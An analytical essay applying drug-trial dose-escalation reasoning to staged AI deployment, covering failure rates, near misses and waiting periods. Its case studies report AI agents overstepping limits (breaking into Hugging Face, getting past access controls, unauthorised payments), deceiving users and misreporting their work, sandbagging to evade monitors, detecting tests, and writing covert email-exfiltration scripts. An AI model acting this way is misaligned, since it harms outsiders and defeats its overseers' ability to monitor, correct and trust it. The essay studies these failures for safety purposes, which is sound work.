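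Google's case is harder to judge. Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. It guessed passwords at one company and found passwords and other credentials for the other two in a public repository. Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. The test should not have let Gemini reach real companies, and a careful agent would have questioned whether it was allowed to use credentials that nobody had given it.

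In the hospital case, a government website blocked a request from an internal OpenAI model, which then got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. That suggests the model was at fault, but OpenAI's setup contributed, because its automated grader marked some of the responses correct. Training with such a grader can teach a model to bypass access controls. A model is therefore harder to separate from its setup than a drug is from the hospital that administers it, since a fault in the training setup can become a habit of a later model.

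OpenAI labelled this incident critical, along with one in which a model changed live systems while looking up public data. It did not apply that label to a third case, in which a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make an unauthorised payment. On a scale based on harm to outsiders, the wallet case would rank at least as high as the hospital case, because somebody's money was at stake.

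GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table in which ordinary tests caught the problem before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted by Mowshowitz) that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release. Since the model misled the people it worked for, its failures would count as dose-limiting events even at grade 2.

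OpenAI hopes to train more models from the same base model. If one of them passes, the fault was in the later training, which log-perplexity does not measure.

### Attribution, intent and safeguards

The agents' intentions should not affect the grade, just as a drug maker's good intentions do not lower the grade of a patient's seizure. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. That may be right, and it matters for retraining the model, but Hugging Face's security team had the same two weeks of work either way.

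Attribution matters more, but mainly for deciding what to repair. If a connection left open by mistake caused the event, the developer must fix its test environment and may not need to change the model. Until the developer knows the cause, it should follow the clinical rule and treat the event as "at least possibly related" to the model. The opposite assumption failed at OpenAI in July, when its security team treated the server outage as an infrastructure fault and the same behaviour returned within days.

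Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. In *Safety and efficacy of MIKE-1 in patients with advanced pancreatic cancer*, investigators may not give patients preventive drugs that raise the number of white blood cells, because those drugs could hide the toxicity they want to measure. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual instructions is likewise a reason to test without them, because testers who always include those instructions will not learn what the model might do when a user removes them.

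But OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and the agents broke into Hugging Face. Testers can solve this problem by switching off only the measures that change how a model behaves and keeping those that confine and monitor it. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not connected them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

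### The nearest things to a toxicity rate

Lists of incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* notes OpenAI's warning that its published cases are not evidence of frequency. Calculating a failure rate requires a known number of runs, which few sources give.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. The institute's August findings covered agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unauthorised actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving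 in the lab*).

The institute later measured a more serious failure in a full simulation. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the victims will later install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

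This comparison comes closer to a dose-response result than anything else on AI incidents, because the same test gave a rate more than four times as high for the stronger model. The figures count completed attacks, so they don't show that Astra was four times as willing to attack. Sol may have tried nearly as often and failed more. The testers had also switched off OpenAI's filters for cyber requests, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

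Anthropic's review found three breached organisations in about 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including a breach. The rate is probably so far below the institute's 8% partly because a break-in is a narrower category than any unauthorised action, and many of Anthropic's runs may also have had no route to the internet. A run in which the model could not have got out is weak evidence of whether it would have. Investigators in the carboplatin trial faced a similar problem with patients who received too little of the drug for reasons other than toxicity, and they replaced those patients instead of counting them as unharmed. An AI developer that wants a meaningful rate should likewise count only the runs in which the failure was possible.

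METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to secureainow's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Most of this cheating would be grade 2. The figure leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents tried to cheat without success.

### Why a 30% rate is not acceptable here

Astra's 29.2% is within the range of toxicity rates that cancer investigators aim for, and at a rate of 8%, a 3+3 trial would move to the next dose about 94% of the time. Neither figure should reassure anyone, because Hugging Face, unlike a cancer patient, had no say in the test and nothing to gain from it.

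Scaling up an AI system can also expose far more people than a dose-escalation trial. In the PR-104 trial, at most one of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity at the tolerated dose, and the investigators could name everyone at risk. An attack rate of 29.2% over 10,000 agent runs would mean about 2,900 attacks. Each attack can also harm more than one person, since tampered software reaches everyone who installs it, whereas a drug reaction harms only the patient.

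A sensible limit for AI would therefore apply to the expected number of serious events, which depends on the rate per task and the number of tasks. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a month and wants less than one grade 4 event a year. The rate must then stay below one in 1.2 million tasks. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3.6 million tasks without such an event. No developer could run that many before every step, so developers need evidence from milder failures, which happen more often.

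### Whether near misses should count

The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for counting near misses. On 12 May, an agent left the first note for other agents on the software server. An agent reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In June, agents gained administrator access to the server. No outsider was affected until 9 July, when an agent took control of the Modal customer's application. If OpenAI had treated the internet access in May as a dose-limiting event, it would have had about six weeks to act before then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others.

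In a more recent example, after an OpenAI agent's context (the text it keeps available while working) was reset, it wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed the case on 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The company suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. The event did no harm, but it is grade 4 when judged by what would have happened if the scripts had run.

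Mowshowitz argues that an incident should count from the moment of intent or attempt, even if someone prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. The carboplatin trial is a partial precedent because it counted a reduced, omitted or delayed dose as a dose-limiting toxicity if toxicity was the reason. The event counted against the dose even though investigators had acted in time to protect the patient. By analogy, a monitor that stops an agent just before a break-in protects the victim but doesn't make the model safer.

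The argument against counting every near miss against scaling is that it penalizes thorough searches, because a developer that examines its records closely will find more reasons to stop than one that barely looks. Incident counts already depend heavily on the effort put into looking, though the available figures measure different things. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes a complaint saying that the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September.

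If detecting a failure halts a scale-up, developers could respond by looking for fewer failures. Even a company with good intentions might hesitate to buy a better monitor if the first result would be a halt. The Next Web said in September that manual audits and outside researchers, never automated detection, had uncovered OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent break-outs. By OpenAI's account, however, a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, although the attack on Hugging Face was over by then. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

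Training a model against the monitor that catches its attempts could also reduce the count, but it might only teach the model to leave fewer traces.

These problems justify changing how near misses count, but not leaving them out. A trial plan already removes most of the benefit of not looking for them, because investigators must examine patients on a fixed schedule and cannot count an unexamined patient as healthy. In the AI equivalent, the plan would fix the number of runs to audit before each step, and an outside body would choose the sample. Runs without complete logs would not count as safe, so a developer with poor monitoring would have too little evidence to move to the next step.

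Near misses should also count for less than actual harm, so that a company whose safeguards work is better off than one whose safeguards fail. One simple rule would grade a near miss one level below the harm it would probably have caused. The email scripts would then be grade 3, a dose-limiting event, while a blocked attempt to open an outside web page would be grade 2 and go into the log. The agents that read the Hugging Face plans and refused to join in would not count, because only their own judgement stopped them.

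## Who uses a new model first, and what a small group can reveal

A developer that has decided which failures would halt a scale-up also has to decide who will be using the model when those failures appear. In a drug trial, the sentinel gets the drug first, then the rest of a small cohort, then larger groups. AI developers also widen access in stages, and the large ones follow roughly the same order.

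### The usual order

| Who or what meets the model | What this stage can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Known dangerous skills and known kinds of misbehaviour, in large numbers | Failures nobody wrote a test for |
| Internal red teams (staff who try to make the model misbehave) | Ways around the safeguards | Ordinary accidents, and tricks that a few people don't think of |
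| Staff at large | Odd behaviour during long, real work | What beginners, children or criminals would do |
| Outside evaluators | Specialised dangers, and the developer's blind spots | Anything that takes more time or access than they get |
| Trusted testers | Problems with real data and outside systems | Misuse, because the developer picked people it trusts |
| Paying customers | Uncommon failures, and the first serious attempts at misuse | The rarest failures, and people who can't or won't pay |
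| Everyone | Very rare failures, and effects that depend on mass use | Little, but the discovery comes too late for whoever it harmed |

Automated tests come first because they are cheap and, in a properly sealed environment, put nobody at risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes that automated tests often give an incomplete picture. It rates evidence from expert red-teaming and uplift studies more highly. An uplift study compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model. Red-teaming and uplift studies both take longer than automated tests and need specialists.

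Models can also detect tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format often revealed the test, as with exam-style questions. A model that identifies a conversation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. For a related reason, many drug trials do not tell volunteers whether they have received the drug or a placebo.

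Staff use shows what a model does over long stretches of real work. Through staff use, OpenAI learned that its long-running model, which had passed the usual tests, kept trying to get past restrictions. But staff use already exposes the company's real systems to the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra therefore had to pass an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

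Outside evaluators are useful partly because they test models in different situations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The results are compatible because the situations differed, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to be safer in the simulation too.

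### Breadth of release as cohort size

Giving a model to more people is most like enlarging a cohort. Each new user gets the same model with the same permissions, so no individual's dose changes, but the developer has more chances to see a failure. Drug companies do the same when they go from a few dozen patients to thousands at a dose they have already chosen.

One reason to treat breadth of release as a dose is that it affects people who never use the model. A hospital whose software has security flaws is at greater risk as more people use the model. Breadth also changes who is in the group. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a group of 50 has about a 0.05% chance of including one, while ten million users would include about 100. Similarly, even if every patient takes the same dose of an antibiotic, resistant bacteria spread faster as more patients take it,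 including to people who never took the drug.

Whether adding users raises the dose depends on who could be harmed. Harm to the user, such as from bad medical advice, depends on that user's own dose, so adding users only increases the number of people under observation. For harm to outsiders, the total number of runs works as a dose. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of runs as well as who has access.

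### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The term staged release became common with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download the weights at every step, so OpenAI could not take any version back. In dose-escalation terms, it raised the dose two- to threefold at a time, with the general public as its cohort.

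Developers that keep their weights private now usually do the reverse, widening access to one finished model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of partners instead of releasing it publicly. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company's reason was that the model was so strong at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and more than 40 less prominent organisations among the partners.

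Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a first group of roughly 50 partners, who used the model to search their code and found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. On 2 June, eight weeks after the start, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. General release depended on safeguards against misuse that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built.

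Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such abilities. Growing from 50 partners to 200 is a fourfold step, while reaching 200,000 would be a further thousandfold step. Anthropic therefore split the release, in effect giving the public a smaller dose of the same drug. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use the November successor, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

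In a drug trial, the decision to dose the next cohort depends on how the last one fared. The conditions that Anthropic published for Glasswing concerned the new members' security and Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic reported how many flaws the partners had found, which is like evidence that a drug works, but it did not report the number of runs or harmful events. The programme has more in common with compassionate use, in which doctors give an unapproved drug to the patients who need it most. It was reasonable to choose the partners with the most to defend, but this would reveal little about misuse because those organisations were unlikely to misuse the model.

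### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra much faster. The table combines its announcements with reports by Fortune (2026), Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), Hall (*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and Digital Trends (*OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*). OpenAI did not publish exact group sizes.

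| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What access depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 1 September | "Alpha testers", a handful of partners, with the full hacking abilities | Selection by OpenAI |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Membership of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme |
| 4 September | Business and Pro customers | A paid plan |
| Days later | Plus subscribers, in the Work and Codex tools but not ordinary chat | A paid plan, with limited use |
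| No date given | Free users | Not announced |

Astra had two rollouts. Paying customers got the ordinary model, which refuses advanced hacking tasks, on a schedule announced at launch in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The full hacking abilities were for the alpha testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so before release it had to be satisfied that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop an agent's work. But it applied this release condition before any customer had used the model. It published no condition that made expanding access from Daybreak members to Pro customers, or from Pro to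 Plus, depend on the previous group's experience.

OpenAI faced commercial pressure to move faster. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained about being left out, and OpenAI's chief executive apologised. Companies on Enterprise plans had more control over their exposure, because OpenAI switched Astra off by default and an administrator had to enable it.

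### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose a first group makes 3,000 runs of a new model and sees no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the group would still see none about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). By the rule of three, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million runs a day, there could still be up to 10,000 serious failures a day.

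The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but one person tends to ask for similar things in similar ways. The correlation between a tester's runs, ρ, is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they all turn out the same. If each tester makes m runs, a total of n runs is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 30 testers make 100 runs each and ρ is 0.1, that is 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275.

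| How the 3,000 runs are divided (ρ = 0.1) | Equivalent independent runs | Highest rate compatible with no failures | Failures a day at ten million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 testers, 1 run each | 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
| 300 testers, 10 runs each | about 1,580 | 0.19% | up to 19,000 |
| 30 testers, 100 runs each | about 275 | 1.1% | up to 109,000 |
| 3 testers, 1,000 runs each | about 30 | 10% | up to a million |

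The correction is approximate, and the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because testers can't measure it while no run has failed. Under one common model, in which each tester has a personal failure rate, the bound for 30 testers is closer to 0.4%, still four times the figure for independent runs.

More work from the same testers adds very little information. If the correlation between one tester's runs is 0.1, they never provide more information than ten independent runs would. If each Glasswing organisation behaved like one such tester, the first 50 could rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, and all 200 could rule out rates above 0.15%, however much code they searched.

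Small groups are much better at catching common failures than rare ones. A failure that happens in one run out of ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent runs. A developer can therefore learn a lot from its first few testers, as long as it doesn't treat a lack of reported problems as evidence about failures that are a thousand times rarer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

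When a test finds no failures, testers can learn more by measuring how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt on any one attempt. Even if that probability is very low, the model may give a harmful answer once enough people ask.

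The worst prompt in a larger set is usually more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues found that the danger grows in a regular way. If we write the highest elicitation probability as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts (k = 6) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (k = 4). k has fallen by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is k = 2.67, or about one success in 460 attempts. For 100,000 prompts it is about one in 60. Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their test set.

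The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the worst prompt, 34% of the method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

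The method assumes that people will use the same kinds of prompts after release as testers did before it, but attackers who learn from each refusal break that assumption. The largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in runs, while going from 3,000 test runs to ten million runs in one day is an increase of about 3,300-fold.

To test an unreleased model on representative prompts, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team repeated the count on real traffic after release. This method tests a model on ordinary users' requests before any ordinary user is exposed to it, which a drug trial cannot do.

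Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within two to five times the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than that assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the ones a developer most needs to know about.

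The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of 170. They attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, and calculate that with a perfect simulation their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even a perfect simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

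Simulating an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the agent's tool outputs, using the right version of the code and records of past outputs. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

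OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour graders missed, although Astra was also more likely to respect restrictions in OpenAI's other tests.

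Developers also need examples of a rare failure to be able to study and fix it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of building a sampler, a tool that produces realistic examples of an unwanted behaviour on demand. No earlier training method beat running the original model until it has misbehaved enough times and then fine-tuning it on those examples. If a failure happens once in a million runs, finding each example this way would take about a million runs.

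### Consent, typical users and identical copies

Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, and they bear most of the risk. In 2026, much of the harm from AI tests fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. This is the most serious difference between AI testing and clinical practice, but medicine has also faced risks to outsiders. The live oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people, and researchers who deliberately infect volunteers with a disease often keep them in isolation. AI developers can likewise isolate their test environments, and they can ask permission from companies whose systems a model might reach, as security testers do before attacking a client's network.

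These measures work for tests but not for a public release, which puts too many people at risk to ask them all. An administrator who enables Astra accepts the risk for a company but not for its customers. For a wide release, the closest substitute for consent is probably a decision by a regulator or a legislature that answers to the public. Project Glasswing came closer to the medical pattern because its partners had volunteered and stood to benefit. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

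Staff are a poor sample of the public, because they know how the model works and their employer has vetted them. Healthy volunteers in many early drug trials aren't typical patients either, but they can reveal severe or common problems before later trials bring in more representative patients. Staff can do the same job well, and replaying conversations from real users can fill some of the gap before release. Outside researchers can do this with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Neither staff nor old conversations can show what criminals will try with abilities that no earlier model had, so red teams have to stand in for the criminals.

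A million varied runs are a large sample for learning how a model behaves across many situations, even though every copy has the same weights. They reveal less about the next model, because all the runs test a single subject. Identical copies also have advantages over patients. Testers can give the same model the same prompt a hundred times or more, as Jones and colleagues did in some of their experiments, and developers can repair every copy at once.

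This reply works only while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour often varied more within a release than between successive releases, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model's standing instructions. A developer that changes those instructions during a rollout can't simply add the earlier clean runs to the later ones.

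## How long to observe before the next step

A large first group can reveal rare failures, but it can't reveal slow ones unless the developer waits. If a fault takes a month to develop, ten million clean runs on the first day are no evidence against it. Investigators in drug trials set one observation window before they treat the next person and another before they raise the dose, both based on when they estimate harm would appear.

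### How trials choose the window

After the sentinel receives the drug, investigators usually wait a day or more. *Safety, Tolerability, Pharmacokinetics, and Drug Interaction Potential of SPR741* describes a trial in which two sentinels received the drug or a placebo 48 hours before the other six members of the first cohort. For repeated doses, the investigators waited 72 hours. In *TRUE-1*, a trial of a possible snakebite treatment in healthy Kenyan adults, investigators planned to wait 24 hours after the sentinel in one cohort and 72 hours in the next two. In both trials, the wait grew as the dosing became heavier.

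The wait before a higher dose is longer. *A phase 1, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose escalation study* tested SHR-1905, a long-acting antibody, in healthy volunteers. A safety committee needed at least 15 days of data from one cohort before approving the next dose. The investigators planned to follow the volunteers until day 113, but extended the follow-up to day 253 because the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, was longer than expected.

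In cancer trials the observation window is generally the first treatment cycle, about 28 days. According to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, this suited the older cell-killing drugs, whose toxic effects usually come early. The side effects of drugs that stimulate the immune system appear later. Among 576 patients with advanced melanoma who took nivolumab, one such drug, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin side effects to 15 weeks for kidney side effects. A typical kidney reaction would therefore begin about 11 weeks after a 28-day window closes.

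Late harm is common with other cancer drugs too. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* cites a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of severe or life-threatening toxic effects came after the first cycle. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, studied 127 patients at one British centre. About 60% of those who had a severe side effect had their first one after cycle 1, whether they were taking older drugs or newer targeted ones.

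The standard window misses more than half of the severe harm. Investigators still use it, partly because they keep examining patients afterwards and partly because longer windows slow the trial. A trial with six dose levels needs at least 24 weeks if each cohort takes four weeks, and 72 if each takes twelve. *Using circulating tumor DNA as a novel biomarker of efficacy* adds that choosing a window usually requires some knowledge of when events happen. For a new class of drug, investigators may not have that knowledge until the first patients have become ill.

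### What plays the part of the half-life

A drug's half-life gives investigators a rough idea of how long to watch. If the half-life is h days, the fraction left in the body after t days is 2^(−t/h), so only about 3% remains after five half-lives. Investigators can measure the half-life from blood samples before anyone has come to harm.

A model doesn't wear off, so it has no half-life in this sense. How soon its faults appear depends partly on how much people use it. A failure that happens once in a million runs takes about 100 days to appear at 10,000 runs a day, and a little over two hours at ten million. Developers can shorten that wait by running more copies, which a drug company can't do with a single patient.

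Running more copies doesn't help reveal faults that take time to build up, such as one that appears only after two weeks of continuous work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists large groups of agents, long tasks and memory as examples of problems that testers can't easily bring out in a short period. It suggests lengthening the wait as models become more capable, much as the two drug trials lengthened theirs. OpenAI's agents left their first note on a shared software server in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so a two-week test that started with that note would have ended long before the attack.

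Someone also has to notice the failure, which can take longer than the failure itself. The most useful counterpart to a drug's half-life is therefore the time it takes the developer to find half of a model's serious problems. Unlike a half-life, this time depends on how hard the developer looks, so better monitoring can shorten it.

### How long failures went unnoticed in 2026

The discovery lag is the time from a failure until the developer learns of it. The table gives rough lags for four incidents.

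| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | About a week |
| An OpenAI model oversteps on a website of Medicare, a US health insurance programme | June | August | One to three months |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | July | Up to four months |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | September at the latest | Up to four months |

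A company can discover a failure before it tells the public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after tracing it to its agents. The September date for Google is the date of disclosure, so Google may have known much earlier, and its true lag in discovering the failure may be shorter.

The lag also depends on which event you count from. OpenAI needed about a week from the break-in at Hugging Face, but nearly eight weeks from 26 May, when an agent first got onto the internet, partly because OpenAI missed the early signs.

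Several of these lags might have been much shorter. Anthropic found its breaches only when it reviewed old test runs, and it could have found the April ones in April if it had reviewed the runs as they finished. The record therefore mostly reflects how developers monitored their models in spring and summer 2026.

The list is also biased in the other direction, because one drawn up in December 2026 can't include a failure from June that takes eight months to surface. Four incidents are too few for a reliable average, but they show that a developer can miss a serious failure for months.

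### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a proposed law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a complete halt but wants companies to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". One of his five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors.

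*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a clause that would impose a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The European Medicines Agency likewise makes it easier to lengthen a wait than to shorten one.

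Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

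Both waits restrict less than the one in a drug trial. While investigators wait for results from one cohort, they give nobody a higher dose, but the 14-day rule blocks only one use of the new model. Anthropic's staff can still use that model for safety work, and the company's researchers can keep improving capabilities with the previous model.

A waiting period counts as observation only if someone examines the model during it. Annawang's proposal connects the two by allowing only safety testing during the wait. A company would file the hash of a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days before using that copy for anything else. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model, so the auditor could tell whether the company later used the same copy it had tested. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency,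 the auditor could release one named copy early to deal with a specific incident.

Nobody outside Anthropic has such a record for the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides where capability research ends and safety work begins. The objection is strongest for research that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as a better method of training it to follow instructions.

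Fourteen days is also short compared with existing safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. For GPT-5, METR had access four weeks before release and spent three of them on active evaluation. Those tests mainly measured what the model could do, which testers can measure sooner than faults that are slow to appear.

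### What a wait of each length would catch

To compare the waits, suppose that half of a new model's serious problems surface within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The share found after t days is then 1 − 2^(−t/30). Nobody has measured this half-life, so the table also shows results for half-lives of 7 and 90 days.

| Wait | Found, if half surface in 7 days | Found, if half surface in 30 days | Found, if half surface in 90 days |
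|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 75% | 28% | 10% |
| 28 days (EU code) | 94% | 48% | 19% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | over 99% | 75% | 37% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | over 99% | 88% | 50% |

If half of problems surface within 30 days, only 28% would appear during Anthropic's wait, whereas the first cycle of a cancer trial catches roughly 40% of severe harm. Amodei's 60 days would catch considerably more than either.

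The delays in detecting problems in 2026 suggest that 30 days may be optimistic, since only the Hugging Face attack came to light within two weeks. With much better monitoring, a developer might find half of its problems in a week, in which case it would find three-quarters within 14 days. A developer can therefore gain as much from monitoring the model closely as from waiting longer, and no wait is long enough if nobody is checking.

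The formula also assumes that all problems are alike. But some would probably surface within hours and others only after a year, so a short wait would reveal more of them than the table suggests and a long wait fewer. If the worst problems are also the slowest to surface, as with an agent that hides what it is doing, the 28% of problems that surface could account for much less than 28% of the harm.

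### What a wait costs

If time horizons double every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate, they grow by about 8% in 14 days, 41% in 60 days and 67% in 90 days. Society would forgo that growth only if all progress stopped during the wait. Longer waits have diminishing returns. If half of the remaining problems appear every 30 days, the first 30 days reveal half of all problems and the third 30 days only an eighth, but the percentage growth forgone is the same in each period.

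AI progress would continue during each wait because researchers would keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of waits in a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each generation of models. It is still short because the previous model is only slightly behind the newest one.

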